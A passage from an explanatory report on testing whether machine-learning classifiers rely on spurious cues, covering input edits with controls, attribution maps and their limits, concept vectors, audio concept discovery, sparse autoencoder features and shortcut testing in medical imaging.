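The last row is poor evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it, though the claim is true in general. BERT's average response in this test was about as large as its response to negation, which was counted as a feature it used. The main difference is that this test had 27 pairs and the negation test had 421. By the researchers' own calculation, the smaller test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, so we don't know whether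 BERT uses this pattern.

The finding that BERT relies on shared words is much more secure, because a test that doesn't edit the input also supports it. HANS is a collection of sentence pairs in which relying on shared words often gives the wrong answer. BERT was right on over 97% of the pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise, but averaged only 9.5% on pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it.

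UNMASK also found ten patterns in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity. Six of them mention religious, ethnic or other identity groups, and removing those mentions lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points. GPT-4o found these patterns without being told which groups mattered, whereas the ten single words with the strongest statistical association were all insults. UNMASK's list also includes insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", whose removal produced the largest drop, 67 points. Relying on insults to detect toxicity is reasonable up to a point, so a person still has to decide whether the model should use the patterns that the edits show it uses.

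Because the patterns are executable, they can also supply group labels where these are missing, which makes worst-group accuracy easier to measure. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to build balanced groups from CivilComments and retrained BERT's final layer on those groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that an earlier study had reached with human labels. Discovering the MNLI patterns and editing the text cost about $10 in language model fees.

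### When the edit causes the flip

The main objection to all these tests is that a prediction may flip because of artifacts the edit introduces, rather than because the feature changed. Cutting out a bear leaves a sharp edge around its fur, and pasting it onto grass may leave it with lighting that doesn't match the new background. Either artifact could change the prediction of a component that doesn't rely on snow. An edit can also remove too little of the feature, which makes the component look less reliant on it than it is.

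An edit can remove too little, as in Ravuru and Srivastava's own example. In the original hypothesis, no temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The code no longer detects a negation, because "cannot" isn't on its list of words, but the sentence is still negative. If BERT responds to negation in general, this edit could leave its answer unchanged, and the test would understate its reliance on negation.

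Other edits change so much that the original label no longer applies. A reviewer checked 100 of the edited texts that UNMASK had accepted and found that 94 still had the right label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. The failures were subtle, such as "never" becoming "rarely", which can weaken a contradiction until the correct label is "neutral". If the correct label changed in 10% of pairs, even a perfect model could lower its probability for the old label by about 10 percentage points on average. That drop is as large as several of the effects in the table, but it is a worst case because the reviewer counted borderline texts as failures.

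RoBERTa received the same edited texts, and for three patterns its predictions hardly changed. Those edits therefore probably preserved the label, and BERT's larger response is probably due to the pattern. We can't make this comparison for the six patterns that both models used. In a separate experiment on film reviews, UNMASK removed words such as "terrible" and "excellent" while keeping the overall opinion, and BERT's probabilities moved by less than 1 point on average. So rewriting a text doesn't always change the model's predictions much, although predictions for film reviews may be less sensitive to rewriting than those for pairs of sentences.

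A control edit answers the objection more directly, because it puts the input through the same processing but leaves the cue in place. Suppose a tester replaces snow with grass in 400 photographs and 60 answers change, a flip rate of 15%. For the control, the tester cuts out the same animals with the same software and pastes them onto snow from other photographs. This time 22 answers change, or 5.5%.

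Since the processing alone can produce 22 flips, the test supports attributing at most the other 38 to the snow, which is 9.5% of the 400 pairs rather than 15%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two flip rates is about 5 to 14 percentage points if no photograph flips in both tests, and somewhat narrower if some do. Part of the difference may also have causes other than the snow itself. For example, grass is darker, so the animal stands out more or less depending on its colour.

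A developer who wants to show that reliance is low should not make this subtraction. Some of the 22 animals might also have flipped if the edit had removed the snow without leaving any other trace, and subtracting them would hide that. Keeping all 60 flips is safer and gives an upper bound of about 18% at 95% confidence.

Xiao and colleagues built a control of this kind into ImageNet-9. One version places each object on a background from another photograph of the same class, and another uses a background from a random class. The table compares two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on its photographs of the nine classes.

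| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on background of the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on background of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

For the network trained on all of ImageNet, only 6.0 points of accuracy depend on the background's class, against 14.3 points for the second network. Without the control, the two would look about equally dependent on the background, because their accuracy falls by 19.9 and 20.7 points between the first row and the third. Most of the first network's fall occurs even when the new background is of the right class. The last row supports this reading, since only the second network does much better than chance (about 11%) on backgrounds alone.

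The control is imperfect but far better than none. A fish pasted into different water may be the wrong size for the scene. About one random background in nine happens to match the object's class, so the gaps slightly understate the effect. Xiao and colleagues also estimate that about 35% of images need their background for a correct answer. That estimate is probably too high because it compares the original images directly with the random-background versions, and so includes any damage from cutting and pasting.

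Testers have other ways to check an edit:

- *Edit both images.* Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto scenes, so Wang and Lu could put the same bird onto a different scene. Both images in the pair are then composites, and an unnatural edge around the bird can't explain the difference by itself.
- *Try several replacements.* *How Far Is Too Far?* uses plain black, plain white and random noise behind its cut-out objects. If the flip rate depends strongly on which one a tester uses, the replacement is affecting the result.
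- *Compare a second classifier.* *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) reports the share of flips that also occur in a second classifier, trained to respond smoothly to small changes. This helps to exclude flips caused by tiny distortions that happen to upset one network. It may also exclude genuine shortcuts, because two models trained on the same data can rely on different cues.

### Cues that an edit cannot isolate

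Snow is a convenient cue to edit because it lies outside the bear, whereas a patient's age affects the whole X-ray. Age changes the bones, heart and lungs, and some of those changes are also signs of disease. If a tester makes an X-ray of a 70-year-old look like one of a 30-year-old, it is unclear what should stay fixed or whether the original diagnosis still applies. No control edit can solve this problem, because the tester would still have to decide what the edited image should look like.

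Scanner noise is slightly easier to handle. It doesn't change the diagnosis, but it is present in every pixel, so a tester can't cut it out, and a filter that removes it may also remove fine detail that doctors need. A tester can sometimes avoid editing by scanning the same object on two machines. For age, the best available option is usually to compare different patients with the same diagnosis, which brings back all the difficulties of collecting balanced groups.

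Generators can introduce the correlation that the tester wants to break. *SCE-LITE-HQ* describes an experiment with celebrity photographs, deliberately skewed so that most blond people were women and most dark-haired people were men. Suppose a tester uses a generator to turn blond women into blond men, to check whether a hair-colour classifier relies on gender. If the generator was trained on pictures with a similar imbalance, it may darken the hair as well. The classifier's new answer would then be correct, but the tester would wrongly conclude that it relies on gender. An automatic check of the hair colour may not help if the checking model was trained on similar pictures, so people need to inspect at least a sample of the edits.

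UNMASK is also limited to cues that a person or program can write as a rule. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it can't find shortcuts based on topic or style. They point out that their edits often remove several patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

The opposite error occurs when an edit removes one cue and leaves others that carry the same information. Deleting the news agency's name from Verma's articles, for example, left all the other signs of the publisher in place. To expose a detector's reliance on those signs, a tester would have to rewrite each article in the other publisher's style without changing its claims.

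## Do maps of important input regions reveal spurious reliance?

Testers can edit out a cue only if somebody has already identified it. The National Academies committee's other check, an explanation capability, doesn't require the cue to be known in advance, because an attribution map scores every part of the input. An engineer can colour the pixels by score to see which regions score highly.

### Three ways to compute the scores

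Write $f(x)$ for the component's score for "bear" and $x_1, \dots, x_d$ for the input features, such as pixel values. The simplest attribution is the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures how fast the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. It describes tiny changes only. A component that is already certain of its answer may barely respond to a tiny change anywhere, even if removing all the snow would reverse the answer.

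Integrated gradients compare the input with a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players. Starting from the baseline, the method switches the features to their real values one at a time and records how much the output changes when feature $i$ has its turn. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

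$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the output when the features in $S$ have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls generally infeasible for more than 20 features. Software therefore samples the orders, or scores patches of the image instead of pixels.

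Both integrated gradients and Shapley values are complete, which means that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the methods with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. For the bear detector, let $x_1$ be 1 if the animal has a bear's shape and $x_2$ be 1 if there is snow, so the detector outputs "bear" only when both are present. For a bear in snow, the gradient is $(x_2, x_1) = (1, 1)$. With $(0,0)$ as the baseline, the integrated gradient for shape is $\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1/2$, and the value for snow is the same. The Shapley values are also 1/2 each, because adding the shape raises the output by 0 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second.

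### The baseline changes the answer

The table gives the integrated gradients for the same detector and photograph with three baselines. Sarpong and Commey work out the first two rows, and the third follows the same way.

| Baseline | Score for shape | Score for snow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither bear nor snow, (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The same bear without snow, (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| The same snow without a bear, (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

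Each row is a correct answer to a different question. But in the last row the snow gets no score, although this detector can't recognise a bear without it. A tester who receives a map from a developer therefore has to ask which baseline the developer used. The baseline in the second row makes a matched pair with the photograph. By completeness, the scores in that row add up to the difference between the component's outputs on the two images, which a tester can get without a map by running the component on both.

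A black image is a common baseline for photographs. The formula for integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black pixel scores zero no matter how the component uses it. A black bear will therefore tend to score lower than the white snow around it.

The other problem is that a half-blacked-out photograph is unlike anything in the training data. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but classifies the scan as healthy when they black out irrelevant parts and leave the tumour visible. Methods that estimate Shapley values run the component on many such images, so these errors distort the scores. Sridhar and colleagues reduce the distortion by adding a small correction to the network's outputs, trained to make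 its outputs on blacked-out images match those on the originals. However, the resulting map explains the corrected network, which isn't quite the one the developer wants to use.

Methods differ in such choices, and their maps often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

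### The horse and the source tag

Maps work best when the spurious cue occupies its own region of the image, as the metal token does in the chest X-rays. If the map highlights the token, the tester knows to investigate whether the model relies on it.

The best-known example is a horse classifier studied by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the pixels. On pictures of horses, the resulting maps highlighted a photographer's source tag. The tag was more common in one class than in the other, so it helped predict the label.

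In their preprint, Lapuschkin and colleagues describe Spectral Relevance Analysis, a semi-automated procedure that can find such a tag without anyone looking through thousands of maps. Software computes a map for each image and clusters the maps, grouping images on which the classifier seems to use the same strategy. A person then inspects the clusters. Unlike slice discovery, this procedure doesn't depend on the classifier's errors. A mutation test on the tag could then confirm that the classifier relies on it.

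Even a cue with its own region can be hard to see on a map. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, point out that many tools take their maps from the network's last convolutional layer, where an image of 224 by 224 pixels has typically shrunk to a grid of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14. Each cell of the 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a small token can share a cell with part of a lung.

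People may also reject a correct map. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a tumour classifier that relies on a small cross at the bottom of the X-ray. A user who expects to see a tumour highlighted may conclude that the map is bad, when the fault is in the classifier. (Trials with planted shortcuts measure how often people notice.)

### Different behaviour, same score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a limit on every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when one model's output is the sum of two others' outputs, the scores for that model are the sums of the scores for the other two. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. For any score a feature could receive, and any way the output could respond to small changes in that feature, a rich enough class of models contains a model with both.

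Suppose two detectors take snow depth as their only input. Both output 0 for bare ground and 0.8 for 10 cm of snow, but a little more snow raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. With only one input, completeness forces its score to equal $f(x) - f(x')$, so both detectors get a score of 0.8 when bare ground is the baseline $x'$. A tester who has only the score can do no better than guess which detector is which.

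The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, but not that ordinary training tends to produce them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that separate scores for each feature fail even on very simple functions that involve a single group of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups of features instead, which for the bear detector might mean one score for all the snow.

### Useful features that don't predict the label

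A suppressor is a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but improves the prediction when combined with others. Suppose a detector tells bears from dogs by the colour of the coat. The brightness of the coat in a photograph, $x_1$, is the coat's real colour plus the daylight, while the brightness of the sky, $x_2$, depends on the daylight alone. The best detector computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2,$$

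which cancels the daylight. If the coat measures 6 and the sky 1, and the baseline is zero, both integrated gradients and Shapley values give the coat 6 and the sky −1. The map marks the sky as important, although bears and dogs appear under the same skies.

This happens with most popular methods. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports simulations in which LRP, SHAP (a Shapley-based method) and several others assigned importance to suppressors. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived the scores mathematically for a problem with two features. Most of the methods they studied gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

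*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that these methods cannot answer questions about confounding, where a common cause links a feature to the label. This is true of a map alone, since snow and sky can get the same colour. But a tester who has the data can also check whether the highlighted feature predicts the label on its own, as G-AUDIT's utility score does. This check would distinguish snow, which predicts the label, from the sky, which does not.

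A careless edit could raise the same false alarm. If a tester darkens only the sky, the detector's output changes, even though it stays the same when real daylight fades, because the coat then darkens by the same amount. Counterfactual invariance therefore requires everything the cue affects to change along with it.

Suppressors can also cause harm. Under a floodlight, the coat could be bright and the sky black, so the detector's subtraction would go wrong. Nobody knows how often suppressors distort maps in practice, and *Scrutinizing XAI* describes the size of the effect as hard to estimate.

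### The watermark experiment

A map might also highlight a source tag simply because the tag is bright and has sharp edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this in February 2026 with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the data:

- *Confounded*: a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- *Balanced*: the same watermark on half of each.
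- *No watermark*: the original photographs.

They trained convolutional networks on each version, using five random seeds and five ways of splitting the data. The networks trained on the confounded version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern but 0.79 on balanced ones. The networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps for every test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels in the image, so a ratio of 1 means the map doesn't highlight the watermark. The table gives the average ratio on watermarked cat images. The edge filter is a standard formula that finds sharp edges in an image without using a network.

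| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it, and they highlighted it most strongly in networks that had never been trained on it. On the same images without the watermark, the ratios were close to 1. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, and the type of training data (confounded or balanced) explained 2 to 3%.

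Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour code, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks did equally well. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area *less* importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks trained on images with watermarks. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is probably responsible. With a baseline of zero, this factor is large for a bright watermark under the usual code but small under the reversed one.

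These results come from one simple type of network, with each method at its default settings. The shortcut was also fairly weak, since the confounded networks still reached an AUC of 0.86 without any watermarks and must have learned a good deal about the animals. Even so, the results undermine the usual interpretation of the horse maps. The horse classifier may well have relied on the tag, but LRP would probably have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had ignored it.

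### Cues that a map has nowhere to show

Blur, sensor noise and overall brightness affect every pixel, so a map has no particular region to highlight. Clark and colleagues tried to address this using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. They described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation so that the mapping methods could score lightness separately. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs.

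This shortcut was much stronger. The AUC of the networks that learned it fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images. Yet for four of the five methods, the importance of lightness depended mainly on the test image's brightness and hardly at all on what the network had learned. Only deconvolution behaved as a tester would want, giving lightness extra importance in altered images only when the network had trained on confounded data.

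A map also can't highlight something that isn't in the picture. The snow rule labels a bear in summer "dog" because there is no snow, but a map has nowhere on the photograph to mark that absence. This can be measured in one version of the watermark experiment, where the watermark always appeared in the same place, so a blank space there pointed to "cat" as strongly as a watermark pointed to "dog". On cats without the watermark, integrated gradients gave that space 1.11 times the average importance in the confounded networks and 1.03 times in the balanced ones, a difference nobody would notice by looking at a map.

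### From single images to whole data sets

A difference that is invisible on one map may still show up in an average over many. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, use this idea in OSCAR, a method for checking whether a model relies on an attribute such as a patient's sex. It compares three models: the suspect, a reference model trained for the same task on data in which the attribute is roughly balanced, and a model trained to predict the attribute itself. The steps are as follows:

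1. Compute a map for every test image with each model.
2. Divide the images into regions and rank the regions in each map from most to least important.
3. Take each region's median rank over all images. This gives every model one profile, which shows where it usually looks.
4. Remove from the suspect's profile whatever the reference model's profile can predict, using linear regression. Do the same to the attribute model's profile.
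5. Correlate what is left of the two profiles.

With $R$ for a profile and $\hat{R}$ for the part that the reference predicts, the result is the partial correlation

$$\rho = \text{corr}\big(R_{\text{suspect}} - \hat{R}_{\text{suspect}},\; R_{\text{attribute}} - \hat{R}_{\text{attribute}}\big).$$

A high value means that the suspect model differs from the reference in the same regions as a model that detects the patient's sex. This partly answers the objection about salience, because all three models receive the same images, so a bright tag that attracts importance in every model will largely cancel out. But the choice of reference is critical. In the watermark experiment, the watermark received the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks, so a tester who used one of them as the reference would have concluded that the confounded network relied on the watermark less than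 the reference did.

Achara and colleagues tried OSCAR on three tasks: recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Each time, they skewed the suspect's training data by sex. For example, only 25 of the 10,000 training photographs of faces showed blond men, and only 25 showed women who weren't blond. The table gives the results for faces and X-rays with two types of network. For the brain scans, the partial correlation was 0.89.

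| Task and network | Partial correlation | Worst-group accuracy | After weakening suspect regions | After weakening random regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces, ResNet-50 | 0.96–0.97 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| X-rays, ResNet-50 | 0.90–0.92 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

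High correlations are unsurprising when hair colour matches gender in 99.5% of the training photographs, because a model trained to recognise hair colour is then very nearly a model trained to recognise gender. The correlation fell when the researchers added more photographs that broke the pattern. For faces, it went from strongly positive to negative, even though the training data still slightly favoured the shortcut. A tester therefore can't treat the correlation as a simple measure of how much a model relies on the attribute.

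The last two columns come from an intervention. Achara and colleagues weakened the network's internal signals from the regions that OSCAR had linked to gender or sex and strengthened those from the regions linked to the task. For faces, the worst-group accuracy of ResNet-50 rose by 54 percentage points, while applying the same adjustments at shuffled locations had almost no effect on average. This is good evidence that OSCAR had found the right regions, chiefly the lower part of the face. For X-rays, the intervention did little. The researchers suspect that the cue is spread over the whole chest, but an incorrect map could also explain the result.

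To judge whether a correlation could have arisen by chance, they shuffled the regions 10,000 times and recomputed the correlation each time. They also drew 10,000 new samples from the test images to get a confidence interval. Shuffling treats the regions as interchangeable. But software enlarges these maps from a coarse grid, so neighbouring regions have similar scores, and the p-values from shuffling may be too small.

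OSCAR needs a label for the attribute on the training images and enough data to train a balanced reference. Anyone who has a balanced test set with the same labels can measure worst-group accuracy directly, and in these experiments that measurement alone gave clear signs of a problem. OSCAR's main contribution is to show where the cue might be, including cues that people can't see. OSCAR also assumes that the same region shows roughly the same thing in every image. That is true of cropped faces, chest X-rays and aligned brain scans, but not of photographs from a park, where a bear can be anywhere in the frame.

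## Can concepts, internal features or training examples explain more?

An attribution map marks places in an input. If it highlights a bear's fur, an engineer still can't tell whether the detector uses the fur's colour, texture or length. Other explanation methods describe a model's behaviour through concepts, features inside the network, training images or edited versions of the input.

### Measuring the effect of a named concept

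The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives an example of a question that a map of pixels can't answer: did the concept "human" matter to this prediction? *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a way to answer it, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The tester defines the concept with a set of example pictures and can choose them after the network is finished. A test for snow works as follows:

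1. Run pictures of snow and a set of random pictures through the network, and record the activity of one layer as a list of numbers for each picture.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the snow pictures, is the concept vector $v$.
3. For each bear photograph, calculate how fast the score for "bear" rises when the layer's activity moves slightly along $v$.
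4. Report the share of bear photographs for which the score rises.

With $a(x)$ for the layer's activity and $h$ for the part of the network that turns this activity into a score, the quantity in step 3 is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v.$$

A tester can apply this method to blur or to a general style because, unlike a map, it doesn't need the cue to occupy a region. But the reported share only counts how many photographs' scores rise with the cue, not how much they rise. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, $a_1$ for a bear's shape and $a_2$ for snow, and the score is $2a_1 + 0.5a_2$. More snow raises the score of every bear photograph, so the result is 100%. If the score is $2a_1 + 0.001a_2$, the result is still 100%, although snow hardly changes the score.

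The vector may also represent something other than the intended concept. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that a positive result can come from entangled concepts. Pictures of snow, for example, are usually bright, so a detector that relies on brightness could appear to rely on snow. Adding bright pictures without snow to the comparison set would help separate the two. Different layers can also represent different aspects of a concept, so *Explaining Explainability* recommends fitting a vector in several layers. It also recommends checking whether the vector depends on position. In its skin-image examples, the vector for dark corners should depend on position, but the vector for a ruler should not.

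### Discovering concepts in sound recordings

TCAV can test only concepts that somebody has thought of. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a pipeline that proposes concepts for an audio classifier and needs only the classifier's outputs. The pipeline divides each recording into 100-millisecond segments, masks different combinations of them, and fits a simpler model to estimate which segments affect the output most. It keeps the most important tenth of the recording and silences the rest.

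Six audio-language models, which describe sounds in words, then caption the remaining audio. For each of the six, a text model reads the captions of 30 recordings per class and lists five recurring concepts. The pipeline reports a concept if it appears in at least three of the six lists.

Bolaños and colleagues tested this on five target sounds, each paired with a cue, another sound that often accompanies it in real recordings. For each pair, they trained one classifier on examples of the target sound that included the cue and another on examples that didn't. Recall in the table is the average of recall for the target sound and recall for all other sounds together. The recall figures are for the classifiers trained with the cue, and the numbers in brackets show how many of the six lists contained each concept.

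| Sound and cue | Recall with cue | Recall without cue | Concepts, trained with cue | Concepts, trained without cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter (5), applause (4) | Beep (4), applause (3), crowd noise (3), explosion (3) |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) | Dog barking (6), animal sounds (3) |
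| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) | Bird chirping (6) |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech (5), car engine (4) | Car engine (4), vehicle horn (3) |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking (4), water splashing (3) | Water flowing (5) |

Recall fell significantly without the cue for every pair except dog and clock, so the researchers concluded that four classifiers had learned the shortcut. The pipeline clearly named three of the four cues. For the fourth, wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which a tester could interpret by listening to the recordings.

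The researchers report no false alarms, but their criterion was lenient. For a classifier that had learned none of the built-in shortcuts, the pipeline passed if its list included the target sound, whatever else was on the list. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, three of the four concepts were not applause. The researchers attribute "explosion" to a captioning error and "beep" to music the pipeline had cut off abruptly. They treat crowd noise as a possible real shortcut, since 21 of the 30 recordings had crowd-related tags. That may be right, but to confirm it a tester would have to remove the crowd noise and see whether the classifier's answers change.

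The problem that Clark and colleagues found with watermarks also applies here. A recording full of laughter could produce the caption "laughter" even if the classifier ignores the laughter. The clock pair is mildly reassuring because the pipeline reported no clock, although a clock may be harder to hear. A better control would be to run the pipeline on recordings with laughter using the classifier trained without laughter. If "laughter" still appeared, the captions would reflect the recordings more than the classifier.

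### Splitting a network's activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down the activity of the first into simpler parts. It doesn't need a list of concepts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model whose individual neurons are rarely interpretable. Each autoencoder takes a list of numbers $x$ from inside the model and rewrites it as

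$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

The features $v_i$ are fixed directions, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of each feature on the current text. The term $b$ is the same for every text, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The autoencoder has 64 times as many features as $x$ has numbers, but training penalises their total strength, so only a few are active at once. This is meant to make each feature represent one recognisable thing.

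To test whether the model uses a feature, a researcher sets its strength to zero and lets the rest of the model run. With $m$ for a measure of the output, the effect is

$$m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x).$$

This resembles a mutation test, except that the edit is inside the model. Running the model once for each feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects with integrated gradients and inspected only the features with large effects. They interpreted each one by reading the texts that activated it most strongly and checking which words became more or less likely without it.

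They applied this to a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the cue matched the label in every example, as in Verma's news collection. They found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's decisions, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and removed those 55. They then tested the modified classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

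| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Predictions unrelated to gender would match it 50% of the time, so removing the features eliminated most of the classifier's reliance on gender. Removing neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers used the gender labels to choose them. The result for features is impressive because the classifier's training data contained no exceptions to the pattern. But the people who judged the features had built the data set and knew that gender was the cue, so the experiment doesn't show how often someone would recognise a cue they weren't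 expecting. The model was also tiny by current standards.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for one subject and reported a worst-group accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for a general autoencoder. It selected features with an automatic search that used the balanced data, whereas the 76.0% matches the result that Marks and colleagues obtained by selecting features by human judgement. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how the features were selected.

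Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that autoencoder features are often too unreliable for debugging. Changing one feature can affect several behaviours at once, and the same change can have different effects on similar inputs. The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. In one case they cite, a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat conversations didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

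Interpretation is especially difficult when two things always occur together. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that responds to them could represent "doctor" or "male", and the data can't show which. The same problem would arise for a feature that responds to bears if every bear in the autoencoder's training images stood in snow. Marks and colleagues partly avoided this problem by interpreting their features on a large, general text collection, which presumably included many women who weren't nurses.

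A cue can also be missing from the list of features. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used did not reproduce 1 to 15% of the variance in the model's activity, and a tester can't interpret that remainder.

### Encoded but not used

A network can encode a cue without using it, as Drenkow and colleagues' skin lesion networks may have done with the patient's sex. Suppose a detector's last layer holds one number for a bear's shape and another for snow, and the output is

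$$1 \times \text{shape} + 0 \times \text{snow}.$$

A simple classifier trained on this layer could detect snow perfectly, although changing the number for snow would never change the detector's answer.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, therefore vary how strongly a network encodes an attribute and measure what happens to its errors. They mainly studied age, which is a difficult case because it affects the risk of many diseases, so some reliance on it may be justified. They count an effect of age as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The test has five steps:

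1. Train a network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age, which share the same internal features.
2. Scale the effect of the age output on those shared features. Positive values make the network encode age more strongly, and negative values make it discard information about age.
3. Freeze the features and train a new layer to predict age from them. Its average error in years shows how strongly the features encode age.
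4. Measure unfairness, meaning how much the rates of correct and false detections vary with age.
5. Repeat with 25 scaling values and five random seeds, then correlate unfairness with the error in predicting age.

A network trained only to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays encoded some information about age. The new layer predicted age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the mean and 6.4 for a network trained specifically to predict age. To check the test, Brown and colleagues dropped some patients from the training data, which strengthened the link between age and disease in one version and removed it in another. They also tested a classifier for skin conditions, looking at its performance on acne. In the table, a negative correlation means that networks encoding age more strongly are less fair.

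| Training data | Difference in average age | Correlation | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Chest X-rays, link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | under 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays, balanced | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Skin photographs, acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The chest X-ray results follow the expected pattern and provide direct evidence that encoding age is different from using it. Among networks that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, but by 47% after training on data with the strengthened link. Measuring only the encoding would not have distinguished the two sets of networks.

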